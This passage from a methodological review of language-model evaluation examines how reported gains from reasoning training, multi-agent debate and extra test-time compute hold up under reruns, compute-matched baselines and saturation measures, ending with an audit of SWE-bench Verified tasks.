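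Reinforcement learning helped more when models had not already been trained on R1's solutions. LIMR, Oat-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo each raised Qwen2.5-Math's MATH-500 score by at least 12 points, although Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored higher. LIMR and Oat-Zero also improved scores on AIME 2024, but not on AIME 2025. Open Reasoner Zero improved on both, and it beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned model on five of the six tests.

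Supervised fine-tuning did best overall, and its gains mostly carried over to AIME 2025. The comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven, because s1.1 and OpenThinker were trained on solutions from the much stronger R1, while reinforcement learning relies on what the model can already produce. Not every supervised gain generalised. OpenThinker2 scored 22.5 points higher than OpenThinker on AIME 2024 but 6.7 points lower on MATH-500, a benchmark its developers had left out of their announcement.

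In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 14 published scores with their own averages over 32 runs. On AIME 2024, they measured 38.5% for DeepScaleR and 30.9% for Open-RS3, both within two points of Hochlehnert and colleagues' figures.

Eight of the 14 published scores were higher than the rerun and six were lower, with a median difference of 1.3 points. On AIME 2024, six of the seven published scores were higher than the rerun, and the seven averaged 5 points above it. Some of the original teams had used different sampling settings or ways of averaging, so the differences don't reflect luck alone.

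Open-RS3 had the largest gap. Its published score of 46.7% is more than three standard deviations above the model's average, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain it. The model's makers may have picked the best of many runs or used a different set-up.

Tu and colleagues also confirmed some strong results. Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, trained with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning, scored 45.6% on AIME 2024 and 33.9% on AIME 2025. R1-Distill, a model of the same size, averaged 28.7% and 22.3% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests.

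### Starting scores that are too low

Chandak and colleagues' clearest case is *Spurious Rewards*, which reported large gains from training with random rewards. It reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500 before that training, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Two other papers on reinforcement learning had found 63.6% and 64.8%.

The reported gains would take the model from 49% to roughly 70% with random rewards and 78% with correct ones. Measured from 64.3% instead, the gains shrink to about 6 and 14 points. Chandak and colleagues report that in some of the other papers, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly measured.

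In the comments on *Incorrect baseline evaluations*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that a better harness might raise the trained models' scores by just as much. The authors agreed that retesting all the models would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The reader had first taken the article to mean that the other results were probably wrong, but after the exchange suggested a milder conclusion, that those papers gave too little evidence to be confident in their results.

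In Hochlehnert and colleagues' retests, three methods that reward correct answers raised the same Qwen model's score from 64.3% by 12 to 15 points, close to the corrected estimate of 14. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards therefore raises this model's score considerably, though by about half as much as *Spurious Rewards* reported. The retests did not include random rewards, so the corrected gain of 6 points for random rewards still depends on the assumption that the trained model's score would not change in a better harness.

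Refusals can also lower a baseline score. When Tu and colleagues tested models on factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a version fine-tuned on R1's solutions left 76. On the questions both versions attempted, accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.5%. A benchmark that scores refusals as wrong would still show a gain, because the fine-tuned version guesses more. Tu and colleagues recommend reporting the number of unanswered questions and the accuracy on questions that both models attempted.

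### Luck in training

All of these tests treat the trained model as fixed. Repeating the training with a different random seed would produce a different model, which might be better or worse. A paired test can therefore show that one trained model beats another without showing that its training method is better.

Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On the question-answering test Natural Questions, significant differences appeared more often than expected by chance if the seed had no effect. On the multiple-choice test HellaSwag, they appeared less often. Variation from the training seed can therefore exceed the error bars calculated over the questions, but it doesn't always.

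Only repeated training can measure it, and that costs far more than running a test again. A few papers from 2026 have done it:

- *SD-Search* (2026), on models that look things up while reasoning, compares three methods with five training runs each. The new method averaged 42.8% and a rival trained with reinforcement learning 40.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. That gap is nearly five standard errors. A third method, which learned from a stronger model's examples, did equally well at 42.9%.
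- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeats its training three times on hard programming problems. The standard deviation between runs was at most about 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1 point for models with 7 billion.

Both papers suggest that careful training can be quite repeatable, at least for scores averaged over large tests. SD-Search still warns against drawing conclusions from any one small benchmark. Other method papers are less complete. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) gives averages over five seeds without standard deviations, but promises to add them, along with paired tests, because results on AIME and GPQA vary so much.

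### Wins on many benchmarks

Papers often respond to doubts about one small benchmark by citing wins on several. If a new method is no better than the old one and has an even, independent chance of winning on each of eight benchmarks, it will still win on six or more of them 14% of the time.

Choosing benchmarks after seeing the results makes a useless method much more likely to look effective. If a team tests such a method on 12 benchmarks and reports the best eight, the chance of at least six wins rises to 61%. This can happen without any intent to mislead. The team may drop a benchmark because the results looked noisy, or add one because a colleague suggested it, and readers see only the final list.

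Teams can also pick the highest-scoring of several saved versions of a model, which inflates the score just as picking the best of several harnesses does. If ten equally good versions are each run once on AIME, and scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the best score will be almost 8 points too high on average.

The 14% figure holds only if the benchmarks are independent, and they often aren't. All eight scores usually come from a single trained model, so a lucky training run can raise them all. A token limit that cuts off the old method's answers can likewise lower all of its scores. If such a shared cause accounts for half the variance in each score difference, every number of wins from zero to eight is equally likely, and the chance of six or more rises to one in three.

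Benchmarks also measure much the same thing, which is why Ho and colleagues could describe each model fairly well with a single capability number. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings across 17 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. A method that makes a model slightly better in general should therefore raise its scores on most benchmarks. Gains on eight benchmarks support the claim that the model is better overall, but add little evidence that it has improved separately at mathematics, science and programming.

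Correlations between benchmark scores are probably weaker when comparing two versions of one model, as method papers do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

The mix of benchmarks also matters. On GeoBench, an image test, Ho and colleagues found that Gemini models did better than expected from their general capability and several Claude models did worse, so a list with more image tests would favour Gemini. Readers can learn more from a list researchers fixed before seeing any results, and from the size of each gain, than from the number of wins.

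### Memorised test questions

MATH-500 comes from a dataset published in 2021, and many copies of its problems and solutions are online. A model trained on them may reproduce an answer without solving the problem.

Tu and colleagues looked for signs of memorization by showing models only the first 80% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer on 58% of the MATH-500 problems, not far below the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured with the full text. It got none right on AIME 2025, which came out after the model. A small Llama model from Meta answered 2.8% correctly on MATH-500 and also none on AIME 2025.

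AIME is a much harder test, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves only about 9% of the 2025 problems even with the full text, so its score of zero there is weak evidence. The Llama model may be worse at mathematics. The 58% is harder to explain without memorization, because the end of a problem usually contains the question. Tu and colleagues also tested whether Qwen models are better at completing text in general, and found no consistent advantage on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

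Contamination produces a gain only if the new training makes recall more likely, since the model had already seen the problems before that training. This might explain why *Spurious Rewards* found that random rewards helped Qwen models but often failed with Llama and OLMo.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues offer another explanation. On a toy problem with two equally good choices, they found that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, drifted towards whichever choice the model already preferred. If it does the same with language models, random rewards would make a model's most common answer even more common, which would raise its score on questions where that answer was already right. This would happen whether the model had memorised the answer or could work it out, so both explanations may be true.

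New exams are the best way to separate memory from skill. LIMR and Oat-Zero showed gains on AIME 2024 that disappeared on AIME 2025. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would tuning a method to the older exam, and with only 30 questions a year, chance may have contributed too. DeepScaleR, Open Reasoner Zero and OpenThinker gained about as much on the 2025 exam as on the 2024 one, which memorised answers can't easily explain. AIME 2025 can no longer provide this check for models trained in 2026, because its problems and solutions have been online for more than a year.

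## Whether gains survive when compute is matched

A gain can be much larger than the noise and still come only from extra computation. A method that drafts several solutions, criticises them and votes should therefore be compared with the plain model at a similar level of compute. The simplest way to use that compute with the plain model is to sample several answers and take a majority vote.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers each question once, uses 4,000 tokens and scores 60%. A new method has the same model write three drafts, criticise and revise each one, and vote. It uses 30,000 tokens per question and scores 68%. A majority vote over seven ordinary answers uses 28,000 tokens and scores 67%. The method therefore gains 8 points over a single answer but only about 1 point over the vote, and only the gain over the vote is evidence that drafting and criticising help.

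The two budgets don't have to be identical, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, points out that the direction of the mismatch determines which conclusion is safe. A claim that a method adds something needs a baseline that used at least as much computation, while a claim that it adds nothing needs a baseline that used no more and scored at least as well. In the example, the vote used slightly less and scored slightly lower, so neither claim is safe. A vote over eight answers, at 32,000 tokens, would be a fair test.

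### The first budget-aware comparisons

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) tested several published methods against majority voting on five datasets, mainly with GPT-3.5. It allowed about 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Its version of multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read and respond to each other's answers, used 18 queries, with six agents and three rounds. Reflexion, in which a model reflects on an attempt and tries again, used 19.

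At equal budgets, voting usually beat both methods on four datasets and did about as well on HotpotQA. The first round of a six-agent debate is the same as sampling six independent answers, so debate and voting score the same up to that point. The agents' answers then became less varied with each round, and a group could settle on the same mistake. Later rounds also use more compute because every agent reads what the others wrote.

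One exception was Tree-of-Thoughts, which searches through partial solutions and abandons unpromising ones. It easily beat voting on the number puzzle Game of 24 with GPT-4, but lost by a wide margin with GPT-3.5. Another exception was on HotpotQA, where voting over answers that each began with a plan beat ordinary voting.

Voting is a strong baseline, but its accuracy stops improving once there are enough samples for the vote to settle on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more samples will not correct it. A method that can solve such questions may compare poorly with voting at a small compute budget but outperform it at a large one.

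Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, asked whether extra computation at answering time could replace a larger model. They matched the two on arithmetic operations, including those used in training. A model with N parameters needs roughly 6N operations per training token and 2N per generated token. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can use

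M + 3(M − 1) / R

times its normal computation per answer before the totals are equal. R is the number of tokens the model generates over its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on.

The larger model was about 14 times the size of the smaller one. The smaller model could spend about 258 times its normal computation on each answer under light use (R = 0.16), but only 16 times under heavy use (R = 22), because heavy use spreads the training compute over many more answers. On the MATH test, the smaller model tended to do better on easier questions or under light use, and the larger one on the hardest questions or under heavy use. The larger model answered only once, with greedy decoding, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do with extra samples.

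### Debate against a single agent

Debate has since had the most thorough compute-matched tests. One of the clearest results comes from a 2025 study by Choi, Zhu and Li, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer averaged 67.0% and a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%. A vote over the five agents' opening answers, taken before any debate, averaged 74.7%. The debate included those same five answers, so it used at least as much compute as the vote. Measured against the vote, debate's apparent gain of 4.5 points becomes a loss of about 3.

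*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 small open models. The average score over four tasks was 80.4% for a single answer, 84.4% for three agents debating for three rounds, and 84.8% for a vote over nine answers. The vote was clearly better than debate only on CommonsenseQA, by 2.3 points. Debate and voting generated almost the same number of tokens, but the debating agents also read each other's answers, so debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. With that many tokens, the vote could have included about 31 answers instead of nine.

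Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for this adjustment. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads only what the others wrote in the previous round, the debate costs as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1) K(K − 1) r

separate answers, where r is the share of an ordinary call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. For five agents, two rounds and an r of 0.8, that is 26 answers, although the agents write only ten. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) describes the same problem from the agents' side: under a fixed token budget, every message that an agent reads leaves less room for its own reasoning.

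Errors in the set-up can also hurt the new method. In Ferreira and colleagues' early runs, long debates exceeded the amount of text the serving software could hold, without triggering a warning. Debate scored 1.8 points below voting until they fixed this, after which the two methods scored the same.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared one agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts. They matched the number of thinking tokens, which a model uses for intermediate reasoning. At every cap above 100 tokens, they found the single agent best or statistically level with the best. They also give a theoretical reason, which is that the agents' messages all derive from the original context and so can't contain more information about the answer than the context does.

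This argument depends on the model making perfect use of its context. Real models overlook things, and rereading or discussing a problem can help them even when it adds no information. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a design with a planner and several workers clearly beat the single agent. With a cap of 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored higher with debate than as a single agent on one of the two datasets, at 47.0% against 41.9%. Prompting the single agent to analyse the question at more length raised its score to 45.5%.

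Debate should help most when each agent holds different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by dividing each puzzle's clues among five copies of a small Llama model. Debate solved 18.2% of the puzzles, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used almost as many tokens. Both did worse than guessing among the four options, which would have scored 25%, and far worse than one call with all the clues, which scored 92.5%.

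Some studies do find an advantage for debate. In *MADIAVE* (2025), which tests models on inferring unstated product attributes, debate scored 87.9%, a vote 86.7% and a single answer 85.7%. Debate and the vote each used ten model calls, but debate used more tokens, so a larger vote might have closed the 1.2-point gap. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) compares several debate protocols on finding errors. On average, only ColMAD beat the stronger of the two models working alone.

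Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed nine published studies. Of 123 multi-agent results that beat a single greedy answer, 53 did not beat a sampled baseline such as majority voting. Most of those 53 had beaten the greedy answer by a margin within the noise. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so 53 out of 123 is not an estimate for the whole field, but it does show how often the choice of baseline can decide the result.

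### Higher reasoning effort

Raising a model's reasoning effort adds computation without any new method. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared lower and higher effort settings for four models in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them.

The abstract's claim that higher effort reduced accuracy "in the majority of runs" is too strong because the 21 comparisons include ties. If effort made no difference, about half of the comparisons would go each way, and 21 out of 36 is not far from half. The result therefore suggests that higher effort had little effect on these agents rather than harming them. The high setting for the Claude models was also only 4,096 tokens.

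Newer results are more favourable. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) tests GPT-6 Luna at five effort settings on 22 visual benchmarks and finds that higher effort raises the average score of every method. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) finds that agents often solve more tasks at higher effort but fail some they had solved at lower effort. Ordinary variation between runs could explain those failures. A paper that introduces a new method and tests it at high effort still has to report the plain model's score at the same effort.

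### Units of computation

"The same compute" has no single meaning. Each common unit leaves something out.

| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Samples or model calls | How often the model runs | How much it reads and writes each time |
| Tokens | The length of the text | The size of the model, and the different prices of reading and writing |
| Arithmetic operations | Length and model size together | Waiting time; outsiders can't calculate it for most closed models |
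| Money | What a user pays | The computation itself, since prices include discounts and profit |
| Elapsed time | How long a user waits | Work that runs in parallel |

Wang, Jain and colleagues preferred to count total tokens, partly because many providers then charged the same for input and output. That is less common now. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a price list in which output costs three to eight times as much as input for all six models. Debate uses many input tokens, so it looks worse when measured in total tokens than in money.

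Which method does better can depend on whether compute is measured in tokens or in time. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, comparing one long chain of reasoning with a vote over several shorter ones. With the same number of tokens, the single chain was more accurate. But the shorter chains could run at the same time, so voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. A user waiting for an answer might therefore prefer voting, even though a company paying for tokens would choose the long chain.

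Models can also rank differently by dollar cost than by token use. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 offered one of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and tokens on three of eight benchmarks, but between accuracy and dollars on only one. Dollar comparisons should also be dated, because prices change quickly. OpenAI, for example, cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release.

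### What belongs in the total

The compute a method uses includes every step that helps to produce its answer, including choosing among candidates, which is easy to overlook. Yang and colleagues count every model call, including those that judge or criticise. On identical sets of three answers to mathematics problems, a model acting as judge chose correctly in 186 of 292 cases and a majority vote in 182. Leaving out the judge saved 12% to 21% of the compute, depending on the model. On programming problems, running each candidate on the public examples gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, compared with 376 for the judge, and used less compute.

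Comparisons of compute should count tool calls separately from tokens, because a search or a software test may use few tokens and still take time and money. The dollar figures in *OpenVLHarness*, for instance, cover model tokens but not running the tools. If a method can use a program that checks answers, the baseline should be able to use it too.

Failed attempts also use tokens. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) divides all the completion tokens an agent used, including those from failed runs, by the number of tasks it solved. Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low reasoning effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. The low setting had the highest figure because it failed more often.

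How the harness handles failures can reverse a result. In Yang and colleagues' programming test, a method in which a judge chose among three candidates scored 8.6 points below a single answer. The judge sometimes returned no usable choice, and the harness counted those cases as wrong. When the harness instead submitted the first available candidate in those cases, the method scored 3.6 points above the single answer with the same compute.

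The compute used for tuning is harder to account for. Snell and colleagues matched a best-of-64 baseline with about a quarter as many answers by choosing a strategy to suit each question's difficulty. They acknowledge that this budget excludes the 2,048 answers per question they used to estimate difficulty. Their method also needed models specially trained to revise or check solutions.

Searching through many designs for the best one also uses extra compute, and it can produce false gains. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search over 20 designs, none of which was better than the baseline. Comparisons that ignored the search showed a gain 24.6% of the time. Accounting for the search cut this to 2.0%.

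Extra training happens once, so its share of the compute per answer depends on how much people use the model. Snell and colleagues' ratio R accounts for this in pretraining, and the same approach would work for a method that needs its own training run. If future use is unknown, it is better to report training compute separately than to divide it by a guessed number of answers.

### Reading an accuracy-cost curve

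A single matched comparison can mislead if the budget happens to suit one method. An accuracy-cost curve plots accuracy against cost over many budgets. *SETS* (2025) describes a common way to draw the curve, which is to try all of a method's settings at each budget, plot the best result, and connect the points. Evaluators should pick the settings on separate questions, as they should when choosing a harness.

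Results from Tran and Kiela make a simple example. The table gives average accuracy in percent over four models and two datasets.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Planner and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 37.6 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 37.9 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 38.9 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 38.6 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 38.7 |

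When both methods are capped at 1,000 tokens, the single agent leads debate by 3 points. Debate needs a cap of 5,000 tokens to reach 42.0%, while the single agent reaches that accuracy with a cap between 1,000 and 2,000 and barely improves with more thinking after that. The single agent overtakes debate between 100 and 500 tokens, so a paper that tested only the smallest budget would have reported an 8-point win for debate.

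That win is doubtful anyway, because a cap of 100 tokens allows almost no reasoning and the Gemini models did not keep closely to the budget that Tran and Kiela requested. Multi-agent designs call the model several times, which led Gemini to produce more visible reasoning for the same nominal budget. A curve should therefore plot scores against the tokens each method used, not the cap.

Another kind of chart plots whole systems as points. A system is on the Pareto frontier if no other system is both cheaper and at least as accurate. These are some of Yang and colleagues' results on 60 mathematics problems.

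| System | Accuracy | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, one answer | 53.3% | $0.026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one answer | 76.7% | $0.051 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, critique and revision | 80.0% | $0.096 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 95.0% | $0.103 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three answers and a judge | 86.7% | $0.176 |
| GLM-5, three answers and a judge | 68.3% | $0.618 |

The extra answers and the judge raised DeepSeek's score by 10 points over its own single answer. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored 8 points higher still with one answer, a difference of five problems out of 60, and cost less at DeepSeek's peak prices. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours, which would make its version with extra answers and a judge slightly cheaper than Opus.

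The version of DeepSeek that criticises and revises its answer is on the frontier, since nothing cheaper scores as well. It is still a poor choice, because sending a random 87% of the problems to Opus and the rest to plain DeepSeek would cost the same and have an expected score of about 92%. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues draw their frontiers with straight lines between systems and count only systems on those lines as good value. On average across their nine benchmarks, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier, and the most expensive model was on it for only one benchmark.

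### One paper's HLE result

*PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on HLE and six other tests. A model with 8 billion parameters makes many attempts at a problem in parallel. The program passes only the conclusion of each attempt to the next round, and a final attempt combines the conclusions it receives into one answer. At the highest setting, the model makes 32 attempts, then 4, then 1. The table shows some of the results for HLE's text-only questions and for HMMT 2025, a student mathematics competition.

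| System | HLE score | Tokens per HLE question | HMMT score | Tokens per HMMT question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one answer | 9.3% | 35,000 | 75.4% | 48,000 |
| PaCoRe, low | 13.0% | 196,000 | 88.1% | 243,000 |
| PaCoRe, medium | 14.6% | 694,000 | 92.9% | 869,000 |
| PaCoRe, high | 16.0% | 1,451,000 | 94.5% | 1,796,000 |
| Starting model, vote over 16 | Not reported | Not reported | 85.9% | 773,000 |
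| Starting model, vote over 256 | Not reported | Not reported | 84.7% | 12,376,000 |
| GPT-5 | 26.0% | 14,000 | 93.2% | 16,000 |

Hu and colleagues print the token count beside every score, which makes their table much more informative than most. PaCoRe gained 6.7 points on HLE but used 41 times as many tokens, and the last doubling of the budget added only 1.4 points. The main table omits monetary cost, elapsed time and the number of runs. According to the text, the HLE scores come from one run and the HMMT scores from 64.

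PaCoRe's gain on HMMT remains when token use is nearly matched. Its medium setting scores 7 points higher than a 16-answer vote while using about 12% more tokens, and increasing the vote to 256 answers doesn't improve it. However, Hu and colleagues ran the vote with the starting model, while PaCoRe's model had 700 further steps of reinforcement learning, each with 1,024 responses. Some of the 7 points may therefore come from better individual answers rather than from combining them. Running the vote on the trained model's own answers would separate these two effects.

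Their comparison with voting covers four mathematics tests but not HLE, so it is unclear how much of the 6.7-point gain on HLE a plain vote would have achieved. Voting should be possible for at least HLE's multiple-choice and numerical questions.

Each token takes fewer operations in a small model than in a large one, so token counts alone don't measure compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token, scored 18.2% on the same HLE questions with 23,000 tokens. Despite its smaller model, PaCoRe at its highest setting used about 23 times as many operations as Qwen, by Snell and colleagues' approximation, and scored 2 points lower.

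### The case for reporting the best achievable score

Some researchers don't need a matched comparison because they want to know what is possible at all. A mathematician who needs one proof may not care whether it took 16,000 tokens or two million. OpenAI likewise advises evaluators to use the strongest realistic set-up when asking whether a system can do a task. A strict budget can also hide a real advance. PaCoRe scored 94.5% on HMMT, while voting stayed below 87% at every budget that Hu and colleagues tried.

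This is a good defence of the score, provided the score is reported with its token budget. Hu and colleagues give the budget in their abstract, where they say that PaCoRe beat GPT-5 on HMMT by using roughly two million tokens. GPT-5 used about 16,000 and was run without voting or combining attempts. The result supports the claim that an 8-billion-parameter model can reach 94.5% with a very large budget, but not that PaCoRe reasons better than GPT-5 would with the same budget.

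### A model results table

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a reporting card with seven fields, including the type of baseline, the resources each side used and the resources used to search for the design. Authors leave unmeasured quantities blank instead of estimating them. The table below adapts the card to the invented example from the start of the section. It assumes 1,000 questions and one run, with the same model, grader and decoding settings throughout. Prices are $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens.

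The method uses more tokens than the vote but costs less, because more of its tokens are input. It is also the slowest of the three, since drafting, criticising and revising have to happen in order. Its 1-point lead over the vote is well within the margin of error.

| Field | One answer | Vote over seven answers | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (95% interval) | 60% (57% to 63%) | 67% (64% to 70%) | 68% (65% to 71%) |
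| New method's lead, question by question | 8 ± 3 points | 1 ± 3 points | – |
| Model calls per question | 1 | 7 | 9, including 3 critiques |
| Input tokens per question | 500 | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| Output tokens per question, including reasoning | 3,500 | 24,500 | 20,000 |
| Tool and outside verifier calls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost per 1,000 questions, with date of prices | $4.35 | $30.45 | $27.00 |
| Typical elapsed time | 40 seconds | 50 seconds | 75 seconds |
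| Calls that failed or hit the token limit | 2%, counted as wrong | 2%, left out of the vote | 3%, earlier draft used |
| Tuning | None | None | 12 settings on 200 separate questions, 72 million tokens |
| Extra training | None | None | None |
| Claim | Baseline | Baseline at a similar budget | Better than one answer; no clear gain over voting |

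## Whether saturation means mastery or lost resolution

Matching the compute of two methods is of little use on a test where both score 95%. The models may have mastered what the test covers, in which case there is nothing left to rank. Or the test may be too coarse to separate them, and one model could be clearly better than another with a similar score.

### A saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are both too close to tell the models apart and near the highest score the benchmark allows. A benchmark that meets only the first condition is stagnated, and it may start to separate models again when a new kind of model appears. A short summary with the same title (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) gives ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, as an example.

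Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models, with scores s₁ and s₅, to the standard error of that gap:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error, and close to 0 when the gap is comparatively large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or more and very high at 0.9 or more.

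Their formula for the standard error divides by √n, where n is the number of questions, instead of the usual n. They made this change because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the usual formula the largest would almost never count as saturated.

Using the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number changes the index a great deal. Suppose the first and fifth models score 94% and 92% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. With the square root, about 14, the standard error is 9.6 points, R is 0.21 and the index is 0.96. With the full 198, the standard error is 2.6 points, R is 0.78 and the index is 0.54, which is only moderate saturation.

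The table shows the same comparison for scores in the study. The last column recalculates the index with the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4.8 points | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Below 0.01 |
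| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Below 0.01 |
| HLE | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Below 0.01 |

The study's appendix wrongly lists GPQA Diamond as having 564 questions. The error makes little difference here, since that count would still give a high index of 0.80.

Neither column is a good guide to mastery. MATH-500 is almost completely saturated, with the top five models all scoring at least 98.2%, yet its saturation is low under the full-n version. The √n version can make an unsaturated test look saturated. The study counts two models as statistically alike if the gap between them is less than 1.96 standard errors. Under the √n version, which enlarges the standard errors, HLE's 11-point gap is only 1.23 standard errors, so its top five models would count as alike, although Akhtar and colleagues say that HLE still separates models well. With the usual formula, the gap is 8.7 standard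 errors.

The index also leaves out the second condition, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as the ceiling. The top model is therefore always at the ceiling, however low its score. LiveBench has the highest value in the table even though its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as probable stagnation but still count LiveBench among the highly saturated benchmarks.

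### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of them taken from developers' own release reports. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them, and very high on 14. In a regression on nine kinds of benchmark property, age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. They found no clear evidence that private test sets, open-ended answers or questions in several languages protect a benchmark from saturation.

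The ranking of benchmarks depends less on how the index is defined than the count of saturated benchmarks does. When the team replaced √n with n, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. When the team compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth, 48% stayed in the same category. The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on how the team set up its index.

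The finding about test size follows partly from the index's formula. Scores of 94% and 92% for the first and fifth models give an index of 0.96 on a test with 198 questions, but 0.74 on one with 10,000. A large test does measure more finely, so the direction of the finding is right, but the regression isn't independent evidence for it.

A benchmark's age predicts saturation less well than the abstract suggests. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant. Age appears to be a more consistent predictor in the regression, but 60 benchmarks is a small sample for a model with so many predictors.

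The result on private test sets is weaker still, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, that would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Comparing public and private benchmarks could therefore hardly have detected a protective effect, however strong. The study gives no reason to think that keeping a test set private prevents saturation, but it doesn't rule it out.

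Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age. This is plausible, but the groups still differed in age, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of expert writing from the effect of age.

All of this relies on public leaderboards, which often differ in set-up and leave out new models. Differences in set-up can widen the gaps between scores and make a benchmark look less saturated than it is.

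### GPQA Diamond

Among the well-known retired tests, GPQA Diamond is one of the better candidates for saturation that reflects mastery. Two experts agreed on every answer, and Epoch AI's reruns came close to the developers' scores. Akhtar and colleagues list no known faults in the test, and Artificial Analysis had no complaint about its quality when it dropped GPQA Diamond from its index on September 4, 2026. The replacements were two tests of professional work, one on long office projects and one on questions about PDFs.

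A score of 94% means 12 wrong answers out of 198. Because each question has four options, a model that knows 92% of the answers and guesses the rest also scores 94% on average. A two-point lead is only four questions, so the test has lost resolution whether or not the models have mastered it.

A fresh set of questions written to the same rules would help distinguish mastery from memorization, as new AIME exams do. If models did equally well on it, they would have mastered only graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences, which is a much narrower skill than scientific reasoning.

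### SWE-bench Verified

The retirement of SWE-bench Verified had little to do with mastery. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI had created this version in 2024, after each of 1,699 candidate tasks was independently reviewed by three engineers.

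It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix with a different function name fails.
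- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description did not ask for. In one case the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

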